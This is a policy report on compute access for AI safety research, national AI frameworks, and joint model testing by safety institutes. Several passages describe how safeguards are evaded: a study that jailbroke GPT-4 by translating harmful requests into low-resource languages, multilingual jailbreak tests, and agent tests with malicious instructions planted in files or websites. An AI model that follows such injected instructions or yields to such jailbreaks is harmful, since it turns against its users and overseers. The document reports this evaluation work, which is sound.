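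Companies also offer researchers some computing power. The UK AISI's Alignment Project, a grant programme begun in 2025, includes cloud credits from Amazon. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for AI safety research in Britain (Meese, 2026, *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia*). It will support academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents (The News International, 2026, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*). Researchers will use it through Nvidia's cloud partners in the UK (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*).

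At $3 per GPU-hour, Nvidia's $50 million a year would buy nearly 17 million GPU-hours, twice the amount in the whole open access call. Nvidia may therefore give British academics more computing power for safety research than the government's largest call of 2026 offered for all subjects. Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies whose models these academics study, so it has an interest in how the public sees AI. But researchers can run any open-weight model on its chips, which gives them more freedom than they would have with credits for one company's products.

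### Conditions on Isambard-AI's users

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI forbid work classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest British security classification. Users may handle material marked "official sensitive" only if they apply suitable controls themselves. Tests that draw on secret intelligence about weapons must therefore run elsewhere.

Users also promise to share useful results with the public. This condition suits ordinary science better than safety research, because the main terms make no exception for results that could help an attacker. If a team finds a cheap way to strip the safeguards from a popular open-weight model, it should tell the developer and publish the general finding, but probably not the detailed method. UKRI and the university could add a sentence allowing researchers to withhold dangerous details or delay publishing them.

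The standard terms also ban commercial use, so start-ups with government backing presumably use the machine under different ones.

The University of Bristol's *Data Processing Terms* make the user's organisation the data controller and the university the processor. Users must have a lawful basis for processing any personal data when they apply, and the university deletes the data within 60 days of no longer needing to process it. These terms can apply even if a team uploads no obvious personal data, such as a list of names, because a model's weights can count as personal data.

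### Canada, India and the EU

Canada funded compute and its safety institute in the same 2024 package, with up to C$2 billion for compute and C$50 million for the institute. Its December 2024 compute strategy allocated up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million to encourage private data centres and C$300 million to help smaller firms buy computing time. The fund for smaller firms pays a larger share of the bill when they use a Canadian cloud provider.

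Canada announced its institute and its public compute funding in one package, but did not give the institute a fixed share of the machines. One per cent of the compute money would be C$20 million, which is 40% of the institute's original five-year budget. A government that plans both at once could easily reserve that much for safety research, but taking it from other users later would be harder.

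India focuses on lowering the price of computing power through the IndiaAI Mission, which pays part of the cost of GPUs that private companies supply. Users book the GPUs through a government portal. At 65 rupees an hour, the 4,608-hour retraining experiment would cost about 300,000 rupees, roughly a quarter of its cost at $3 an hour. This makes experiments of that size affordable for a university department. However, the subsidy only helps people who can pay the rest, and the cheapest chips may be too slow or have too little memory for the largest open-weight models.

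The EU's AI factories offer supercomputers along with advice and training for users. Start-ups and small firms can apply for up to 5,000 GPU-hours to try out the machines, up to 50,000 through a faster route, or more for large projects. The factories aim to decide on small requests within days, which would suit a researcher responding to a newly released model. But the routes for firms are meant for innovation, and a group trying to show that someone else's product is unsafe may find it hard to describe its work as innovation.

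### The United States and the bill to codify its pilot

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, data and access to models, so the pilot does not rely on one national machine. Researchers apply for the resources they need. The first call for projects focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but the pilot has since supported research on many other subjects.

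On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to put the NAIRR into law, Roll Call reports. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. He also included the NAIRR in his draft AI framework with Lori Trahan. A law would make it harder for a later administration to end the programme, but researchers would still depend on Congress to fund it each year.

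The American government has recently put much more money into using AI for science. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department. The agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, or fewer than 6%. Safety researchers who have to compete in a programme like this will need a very good scientific case as well as a safety case.

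None of the five programmes has a fixed public share for outside safety research. Even five per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity, about 2.4 million GPU-hours, would be enough for more than 500 of the retraining experiments above. The usual objection to reserved capacity is that it may go unused. Officials could avoid that by offering other users any hours that safety researchers have not booked a few weeks beforehand.

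### Idle machines and long queues

Public compute can sit idle even in a year when it is oversubscribed. Grants of GPU-hours often come without money for staff, as in the AIRR's Gateway route and its open access call, so a university may win 100,000 hours and have nobody free to use them. Gateway users must also finish within three months, and the open access call let teams delay their start only slightly. If a GPU costs $3 an hour but is used only half the time, each useful hour costs $6.

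The British programme seems to have avoided the worst of this at first. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that an official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics found that 43 universities had used the AIRR for 414 projects and that capacity had been sufficient. About two-fifths of users said the AIRR had led to innovations or new products or services, though their answers may be favourably biased because they received the computing time free.

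The evaluation also found early signs that capacity was limiting demand. One cause is Sovereign AI, a government venture fund that gives compute to start-ups. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, each selected company can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours. Eight companies with the maximum award would use as much compute as the entire open access call.

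New machines may not arrive in time. A planned supercomputer in Edinburgh led to a long political argument about whether the previous government had ever set money aside for it. Forecasts of demand are not much help either. Salmon reports an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that British users now need 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even the lower figure for today is equivalent to about 3.8 million GPUs running all year.

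Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of current demand. That share of the demand would be about 5 billion GPU-hours, a hundred times what Isambard-AI could supply, so the percentage cannot refer to GPU-hours. It may instead reflect how survey respondents get their computing time. Governments should plan from actual applications and waiting times until the forecast is easier to interpret.

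Queues especially harm safety research because models change quickly. Applications for the open access call closed on 17 July and the earliest projects started on 24 August, 38 days later. By then, a newer model might have replaced the one a team wanted to study. The UK government's *Cloud access call*, a pilot that gave researchers credits with commercial cloud providers, was faster. It opened on 17 July and closed a week later, with projects due to begin in August. Renting from cloud companies lets a government add capacity quickly, but a one-week window favours researchers who already have a proposal written, so a small fund that stayed open all year would be fairer.

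### Security for model weights

A shared supercomputer is a poor place to store the weights of an unreleased model. Hundreds of people may have accounts on it, and many need to install their own software. Isambard-AI's users are responsible for configuring their access and protecting their files. The university keeps no backups of users' data and generally limits its liability to £1,000. These are normal terms for an academic service, but a developer whose weights could be worth billions of dollars would probably not accept them.

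An institute should therefore have its own small, isolated cluster for confidential models and use the national machine for open-weight ones. The 64 GPUs in the retraining example would make up just over 1% of Isambard-AI. The institute's own cluster will be idle some of the time, but this is acceptable because it will be ready when a developer offers access for only a few days.

Outside researchers also need some security, even if they use only open-weight models, because removing a model's safeguards in an experiment creates a version that criminals might want. The compute programme could ask applicants who will have access to such a model and when they will delete it. It should not demand the same precautions from everyone, because a student testing a small, harmless model has little worth stealing.

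### Credits from the companies whose models are under test

Companies will provide up to two-thirds of the £300 million announced for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. None of this is cash, as Stan notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), so the lab cannot use it to pay salaries.

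The credits are valuable because leading models could help the lab with its aims of detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up work on vaccines. The lab will be an independent non-profit whose main job is to use AI models rather than evaluate them, so its conflict of interest is milder than an AI safety institute's would be in the same position.

But the lab will also study biological risks that AI makes worse. If its scientists found that an OpenAI model helped people design a pathogen, they would have to report on a company that provides a third of the lab's announced resources. Even without pressure from OpenAI, a director who expects to ask for more credits next year may soften the report's wording.

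Credits can usually be spent only on the donor's products, which can also influence what researchers study. A team with free access to Claude may test Claude and neglect an open-weight model that is easier to misuse. When the American NAIRR pilot began, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. The credits helped researchers who could not otherwise have afforded the work, but also gave them a reason to choose OpenAI's models.

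The donor sets the price of a token, so £100 million in credits may buy much less if prices rise. A government can also interrupt access. The United States suspended foreigners' use of two Anthropic models in June 2026, and British credits for those models would have been useless until it lifted the controls.

An institute should pay for its core tests with public money. At the assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the example test costs $10,000 on a closed model, a small expense for avoiding an obligation to the model's developer. A large institute can afford even the $100,000 version if it saves the longest tests for the most important models. Poorer institutes may have to accept credits from developers, and outside researchers often have to as well.

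When a company gives testers credits to use its models, the agreement should fix the amount in tokens, set an end date that does not depend on the findings, and give the company no veto over publication. It should also bar the company from training on the testers' prompts, since a model that has already seen the test may do better on it without being any safer. Ideally, several companies would contribute to a common fund, and a public body would decide who receives the credits. Researchers could then criticise a donor without relying on it for their next credits.

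## Writing safety, inclusion and transparency into one national framework

Public GPU time can go to a team looking for dangerous abilities in a model, a start-up building a product, or a university working on speech recognition for a language that few companies support. A national AI framework is the set of laws, policies and programmes in which a government chooses between such goals and says who will pursue them.

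The governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to support safety institutes also described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" in their *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The leaders called for governments to bridge digital divides between and within countries and to promote linguistic and gender diversity. The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries, including India and Kenya, agreed the AI Seoul Summit statement on the same three goals. In it they acknowledged their "different domestic capacities", which matters for countries that have no supercomputers or test teams.

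Inclusion, the more common word for the third goal, means that AI's benefits reach all groups, regions and languages and that its harms do not fall on some groups more than others. The public needs transparency, which was not one of the three goals, to tell whether a government is meeting them. Disclosure duties can apply to developers, organisations that use AI, or the safety institute itself, so a framework should specify which.

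### Four questions for each goal

Neither Seoul text binds anyone or sets money aside. A national framework can do both, and a reader can test it by asking four questions about each goal:

1. Which body is responsible?
2. What binding duty is there, and on whom?
3. How much money does the goal have of its own?
4. What result would show success or failure?

The sentence "AI should work for everyone" answers none of these questions. A hypothetical rule that answers them all would require the health ministry to test every AI diagnostic tool in the country's five most widely spoken languages before public hospitals buy it. The ministry would have $20 million a year for this work and would publish each tool's error rate by language. Hospitals could not buy a tool whose error rate in one language was more than twice its rate in another. Critics might find this limit too strict or too lax, but they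 could check whether the ministry had kept to it.

### India's mission, guidelines and summit

India's framework has grown in three steps. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion at the time (PMIndia, *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*). In November 2025 a committee appointed by the electronics ministry published *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026 the government hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, with "AI for All" as its central theme. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, notes that India emphasised farming, health care, education and access to finance, while some richer countries concentrate on frontier models.

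The government's safety institute is the obvious body to handle the first goal. IndiaAI, which runs the mission, says the institute must ensure that AI in India is safe, secure, inclusive and trustworthy. Ravindran and colleagues also want it to test systems, draft standards, train officials, explain how existing laws apply to AI, and forecast AI's effects on jobs and competition.

It is less clear how much of the institute exists. IndiaAI announced in its May 2025 call for partners that the government had established it. But in July 2026 a minister told parliament that the government was still setting it up, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). An October opinion article, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), treated it as something India still lacked. The most likely explanation is that some partner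 institutions have started work while the central hub has few staff of its own.

The guidelines create no binding duties. Ravindran and colleagues thought that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks and that India did not yet need a separate AI law. For instance, criminal law and the Information Technology Act already cover using deepfakes to impersonate people. The committee also found gaps. For example, India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus because some families would use them to abort girls, but an AI model that reads medical scans might also reveal the sex. The committee wanted the government to review that law.

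For other risks, the committee preferred voluntary measures backed by incentives such as public certification. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". It also lists binding 2026 rules for online platforms, including shorter deadlines for taking down harmful AI-generated content. These rules matter for inclusion because deepfakes harm women in particular, as both documents point out.

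| Goal | Responsible body | Binding duty | Money | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | IndiaAI Safety Institute, with sector regulators | General laws; nothing specific to frontier models | 20.46 crore rupees over five years | None in the guidelines |
| Innovation | Electronics ministry, through IndiaAI | None | Most of the mission's budget | Numbers of GPUs, projects and models |
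| Inclusion | Shared between ministries | General laws; rules on AI-generated content | 882.94 crore for skills, and parts of other budget lines | Numbers of training labs and fellowships |
| Transparency of companies | Sector regulators | Some duties on platforms; risk reports are voluntary | No separate budget line | None in the guidelines |

The Indian government may be moving away from a purely voluntary approach. By April 2026 it had formed an AI Governance and Economic Group, which was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). On 8 October the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days, covering safety, skills, inclusivity and limits on harm (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*).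 Two months later the ministry had still not released it, citing developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, 2026, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*).

### India's budget split

India has published its AI priorities in more detail than most governments. The table uses figures a minister gave parliament in December 2024, from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

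| Part of the mission | Crore rupees over five years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, which develops Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The mission allocated 223 times as much to compute as to safe and trusted AI, and five times as much to overheads. The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* (2026) puts government spending on the summit by 9 March 2026 at 65 crore rupees, more than three times the mission's five-year allocation for safe and trusted AI.

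The 0.2% does not measure how much of India's whole effort goes to safety. GPUs cost far more than researchers, so even a government that cared equally about both would spend more on GPUs. Researchers can also use the subsidised GPUs for safety work, and other public bodies, such as the national team that responds to cyberattacks, have their own budgets. The cabinet approved the total ten months before the ministry announced the safety institute, so the planners may not have had an institute in mind.

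Even so, the sum is tiny, at about $490,000 a year at 2024 exchange rates, compared with the UK AISI's baseline budget of about $80 million. Salaries are lower in India, but not low enough for this sum to fund all the institute's tasks.

Comparing the Indian and British budgets also means comparing work on everyday harms with work on extreme ones. The Indian ministry chose eight projects to fund, and at least three deal with bias or fairness. For example, the National Institute of Technology Raipur is working on bias in health care systems, and Civic Data Labs is building a free tool that lets the public help audit algorithms. None of the eight project titles mentions weapons or loss of control.

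Actual spending has also fallen well short of the plan. According to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026), a parliamentary committee found that the mission spent 19.24 crore rupees in its first financial year and 256.86 crore in the next, up to December 2025. Together, these amounts are 2.7% of the five-year total. The ministry blamed the time it took to set up the organisation and agree its rules.

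The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government first budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025/26 and later cut this to ₹800 crore. For 2026/27, the ministry again asked for ₹2,000 crore and got ₹1,000 crore.

Nobody outside the government can say how much of this reached safety work. A parliamentary answer of February 2026 gives planned sums for each part of the mission but no actual spending, according to the website veda.ng. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now made the same complaint about the safety institute in ThePrint's *Budget 2026 allocates Rs 1,000 crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The 44% and 0.2% are therefore good evidence of what planners wanted in 2024 but not of what India has done since.

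### Counting labs and fellowships

India measures inclusion mainly by counting what it provides. ANI reports that by July 2026 the government had approved 543 data and AI labs in vocational colleges in smaller cities and awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions. By August, 237 projects had access to subsidised compute, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

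These totals may not show who is left out. Students from Tamil Nadu, which has about 5% of India's people, received 162 of the 686 fellowships, or 24%. The awards may have been fair, since Tamil Nadu has many engineering colleges, but the national total would be the same if no student from a poorer state had received one. In March, News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026) gave a more useful breakdown for compute. Government bodies had 78 of the projects, start-ups and small firms had 46, and researchers had 27.

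The government could measure inclusion better by recording results by region and language. For example, it could publish how many fellowships each state receives per million people, or how often a public chatbot answers farmers' questions correctly in each language it offers.

### South Korea's duties on safety, labels and vulnerable groups

South Korea wrote its goals into the AI Basic Act. Most of the act's duties, in force since January 2026, fall on companies.

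The safety duties depend on a system's size and use. A developer that trains a system with at least 10^26 calculations must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, prepare to respond to accidents, and report the results to the science ministry. A company that offers a system for "high-impact" uses, such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage the risks, have people oversee the system, keep records and, where technically possible, explain how the system reached its result.

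The size threshold is simple to apply but only roughly indicates danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training, so a future model could fall below the threshold and still help with a cyberattack. The government set the threshold by decree and can therefore lower it without going back to the National Assembly.

Under the act's transparency duties, companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI. They must also label what a generative system produces, with especially clear labels on realistic fake images, sound and video. Artists may label their work in a way that does not spoil it.

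The duties towards vulnerable groups are weaker, and most fall on the state. The government must help all citizens adapt to AI, and its ethical principles for AI must cover accessibility. At the end of 2025 the National Assembly added support for people who find AI hard to use, such as older people and people with disabilities. Companies with high-impact systems need only "make efforts" to assess the effects on people's basic rights. But public bodies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment, so companies that want government contracts have a reason to do one.

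| Goal | Responsible body | Binding duty | Money | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Science ministry, with help from the safety institute | Risk management for very large systems and high-impact uses | No fixed share in the act | None in the act |
| Innovation | National AI committee and science ministry | The government must write a plan every three years | Set in each year's budget | Left to the plan |
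| Inclusion | Science ministry and other public bodies | Mainly on the state | No fixed share in the act | None in the act |
| Transparency of companies | Science ministry | Notices to users and labels on AI output | No fixed share in the act | None in the act |

The penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that breaks the safety duties first gets an order to correct the problem and can be fined only if it ignores the order. Ravindran and colleagues describe this as "moderate enforcement". For a frontier developer with billions in revenue, a public order to suspend a service would matter much more than the fine.

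South Korea therefore does much better than India on binding duties, but its act does not specify how much the government will spend on each goal or how it will judge the results. The three-year plan is the natural place for these details.

### Canada, Japan and Kenya

Canada has a body responsible for AI safety and money for it, but no general AI law. Its draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The 2024 budget gave the safety institute C$1 for every C$40 it gave to compute, a far higher proportion than in India. Canada's best binding rule is a 2019 directive that requires federal departments to assess the effects of an automated decision system and publish the assessment before they start using the system.

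Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for companies, but the national plan it requires set a long-term goal of getting 80% of the public to use AI. The goal is measurable, but the government could meet it even if most of the people left out were old, poor or disabled. A separate target for those groups would help measure inclusion as well as adoption.

Kenya published an AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 that includes ethics and inclusion. The country's firmest legal duties come from the Data Protection Act of 2019, which limits decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. Kenya can enforce that law now, whereas an institute would take years to build. For a country with little money, a few enforceable duties may be more useful than an institute with a broad mandate and no staff.

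### Why the British and American institutes dropped fairness

The United Kingdom and the United States narrowed their institutes' remits within 13 months of signing the Seoul Declaration. The British government said its renamed institute would not focus on bias, but it did not say that bias was harmless. British equality law already forbids employers to discriminate, whether a manager or a program makes the decision, and the equality and data-protection regulators enforce the rules. Twelve days after the renaming, the government published a separate plan on digital inclusion, which covers areas such as access to devices and basic skills.

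This division is defensible, because an expert on pathogens has no special insight into unfair hiring. Its weakness is that the equality regulator cannot test a frontier model itself. If a chatbot gave worse medical advice to people who write in non-standard English, the institute would have the staff and access to discover the problem, but it would not have been instructed to look for it.

In 2025 American officials changed what they meant by bias. In March Wired reported that NIST had removed mentions of "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its terms for the institute's research partners, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In its AI Action Plan in July, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guide to AI risks. The same month, the president ordered federal agencies to buy only language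 models that were ideologically neutral.

The renamed center then tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for one kind of political bias. In its September 2025 evaluation, it reported that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. A government should know whether a popular foreign model spreads propaganda, but the center has shown less interest in whether a model treats groups of Americans differently.

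Political bias is also harder to measure fairly than a difference in error rates. Two testers can agree that a speech system misunderstands 12% of one group's sentences and 4% of another's, but they may never agree on what a neutral answer about abortion would be. A government that wants its institute to study political bias should publish the questions and scoring rules so that people with other views can check them.

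### Where the goals conflict

Safety and inclusion conflict most clearly over open models. Researchers can adapt an open-weight model to a neglected language and run it without paying a foreign company, but the developer cannot take the model back if criminals remove its safeguards. India has backed 20 proposals for home-grown models, 12 for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and 8 for small language models. In 2025 it chose the company Sarvam AI to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, or weights.

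A single rule for all 20 would make little sense. A small model that turns spoken Odia into text could hardly help anyone make a weapon, but a large general model might. For large general models, the government could make its support conditional on a safety test before the developer publishes the weights. The test should measure how much the model adds to what criminals can already download. If better open models are already available, withholding an Indian one would disadvantage Indian users and protect almost nobody.

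Disclosure can also weaken security, because a company that publishes exactly how testers got past its safeguards helps attackers. Ravindran and colleagues ask companies to publish reports on the risks their systems pose in India, and to share a report confidentially with regulators if it contains "sensitive or proprietary information". This exception is too broad, because "proprietary" could cover nearly everything a company knows and the company would decide what qualifies. A regulator should make that decision, and the company should still publish the kind of risk, its severity and whether it has fixed the problem. It could withhold the testers' method, with a set date for reviewing that decision.

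Tests for unfair treatment need information that privacy law protects. A bank cannot check whether its lending system rejects too many people of one religion or caste without data on that trait. The EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. Other countries could adopt a similar exception and have their data-protection authorities supervise it.

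Labels on AI-generated content raise a smaller version of the same problem. A hidden mark that lets police trace a deepfake to its maker could also identify someone who used AI to disguise their voice while reporting corruption. Ravindran and colleagues acknowledge this privacy risk and add that malicious users may evade the marks. South Korea's act requires a label that says only that AI made the content, which does not identify the person who used it.

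The guidelines' general rule for such conflicts is that, "all other things being equal", responsible innovation takes priority over "cautionary restraint". Other things are rarely equal, so the rule settles few real cases, but it does require anyone who wants to restrict a product to show that it is dangerous. That requirement is reasonable for a crop-advice app, where mistakes are noticed quickly and the developer can correct them, but much less reasonable for a model that nobody can recall after its release.

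The goals can also support each other. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several such languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, while the same requests in English almost never worked. GPT-4 is now old, but an institute that tests safeguards only in English may still miss a weakness that anyone with translation software can exploit, and leave speakers of other languages with less protection. India's interest in its own languages is therefore useful to countries that care only about security.

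### One framework or separate bodies

The best argument for a single framework is that it forces a government to make its choices in public. Critics can point to safety's 0.2% share of India's AI mission budget because the mission funds compute, skills and safety together. If three ministries had each published their own programme, few people would have noticed the imbalance. A single framework also gives officials a place to settle conflicts over open models or sensitive data, and saves small firms from reading three sets of rules. A country with few specialists may have no choice but to adopt one, since the same people would have to staff every body.

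When one ministry pursues all the framework's goals, it tends to favour the one with the most money and the most visible results. India's electronics ministry promotes AI, pays for the GPUs and oversees the safety institute. Its minister can announce thousands of GPUs but may have nothing to announce after a successful safety test.

Separate bodies also protect goals from a change of government. Officials removed fairness from the work of the British and American institutes by issuing a press statement and revised terms. British ministers could not have removed discrimination from the equality regulator's work so easily, because Parliament put it there by law. An institute responsible for every goal gives its opponents more reasons to attack it, and may lose its security work in a dispute over another goal.

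A government can cover safety, inclusion and transparency in one framework and leave the work to several bodies. In the framework, it would state the goals, answer the four questions for each and name a committee to settle conflicts. The safety institute would keep a narrow remit but, with little extra work, would also break down the results of its existing tests by language and, where the data allow, by group of users. It would report any large differences to the equality regulator, which could then act on evidence it cannot produce itself.

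Each goal should also have its own budget line, with spending published every year. One per cent of the budget for India's mission would be about 104 crore rupees, which is five times the present allocation for safe and trusted AI and roughly what the mission set aside for overheads.

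## Testing jointly with other countries' institutes

An institute that wants to break down its test results by language needs people who speak those languages, and few institutes employ enough of them. Foreign partners can supply these speakers and share test methods, and also results that a small institute could not produce alone. In a July 2025 exercise, each team of checkers covered one to three languages and together the teams got results in nine, as Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

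A small institute may also need partners to learn anything about unreleased models. Some developers told CFG in 2024 that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, rather than because it was first. If developers generally choose testers by the quality of their work, they will rarely choose a new institute with a dozen staff.

The simplest partnership is between two institutes. In April 2024, the British and American governments signed a memorandum that provided for joint tests and staff exchanges. That November, their institutes published a joint evaluation of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports that they found the model gave answers its safeguards should have prevented. Both institutes had their own agreements with Anthropic, so neither had to ask the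 other for access. A country without such an agreement would be in a much weaker position. The Digital Watch article also mentions a British partnership with France.

### The network formed after Seoul

On 21 November 2024 in San Francisco, ten members launched the network promised in the Seoul statement of intent, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had signed it but did not join the network.

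In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator and appears to still hold that role. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's changing priorities and the pace of AI development.

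Members' own websites confirm the change of name. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, uses the new name and lists the same ten members. NIST, which hosts the American member, also uses it in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

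At the time of the Seoul meeting, the network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose a test that suits the question, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full ability, and log and debug the runs. France's institute added advice for evaluators with few resources, recommending that they first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it reveals something. A new institute can adopt all of this guidance free of charge.

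### Three exercises

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The second and third each had two parts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who did what in these exercises, found no later exercise.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions |
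| February 2025: safeguards | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 10 | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts |
| February 2025: hacking | United Kingdom | Mistral Large | English, with Japanese and Korean translations | 40 hacking tasks and 13,000 prompts from a French test |
| July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | 9 | 156 agent tasks per language |
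| July 2025: hacking | United Kingdom | Two unnamed open-weight models | Not varied | 119 hacking tasks |

The members wanted to improve their methods rather than rank models, and the models are now old. The results are still useful evidence of how much a score depends on the test.

### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same maths test to the same model and got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. They compared code and logs and found two causes that an institute working alone might never have noticed: how their programs extracted the final answer, and limits on the length of the model's reasoning. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and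 the British 94.8%.

For the reading test, the three teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The other two teams used basic instructions. The model scored 77.5 with Singapore's prompt, which included four worked examples, and 73.3 with Britain's, which had none. Both approaches are valid, since a basic prompt is closer to what a casual user gets and a refined one better shows what a determined user could achieve. But a government that saw only the highest and lowest scores could easily mistake them for results from different models.

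The American team also ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the team's examples of step-by-step reasoning were all in English, which may explain part of the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

For the second exercise, Singapore gave both models the translated prompts, which covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past safeguards. Another AI model, known as a judge, scored the answers, and speakers of each language at the partner institutes checked the scores.

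*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human checkers accepted, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results were generally a little worse in other languages than in English, and they were weakest on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. On privacy, however, the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in their best other language.

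The AI judge disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. They disagreed most often when the model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, the model was asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. It explained what the sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human checker did not. If the human checkers were right, an institute that relied on the judge alone would have misjudged almost one in five Japanese answers.

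Human checkers bring their own assumptions. Canada's team translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant to test misuse no longer worked. Before they start, partners therefore need to agree on which country's law applies.

The hacking part involved 800 runs on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and 130,000 on the French test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no success rates for these runs. Its main lesson is that the teams avoided having to reconcile results afterwards by agreeing their prompts in advance and all using Inspect, the British testing software.

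### Testing agents

The third exercise tested AI agents with simulated tools, so that mistakes could not harm anyone. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. In others the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a malicious instruction, or a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person.

The closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller open-weight one 23%. Not every failure involved harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not complete it. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such execution failures.

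The Farsi results show that a good safety score can mislead. The open-weight model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. Canada's analysts concluded that this was because it was worse at following the malicious instructions and using the tools in Farsi, not because it was more cautious. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. Testers should therefore report a model's ability in a language alongside its safety score.

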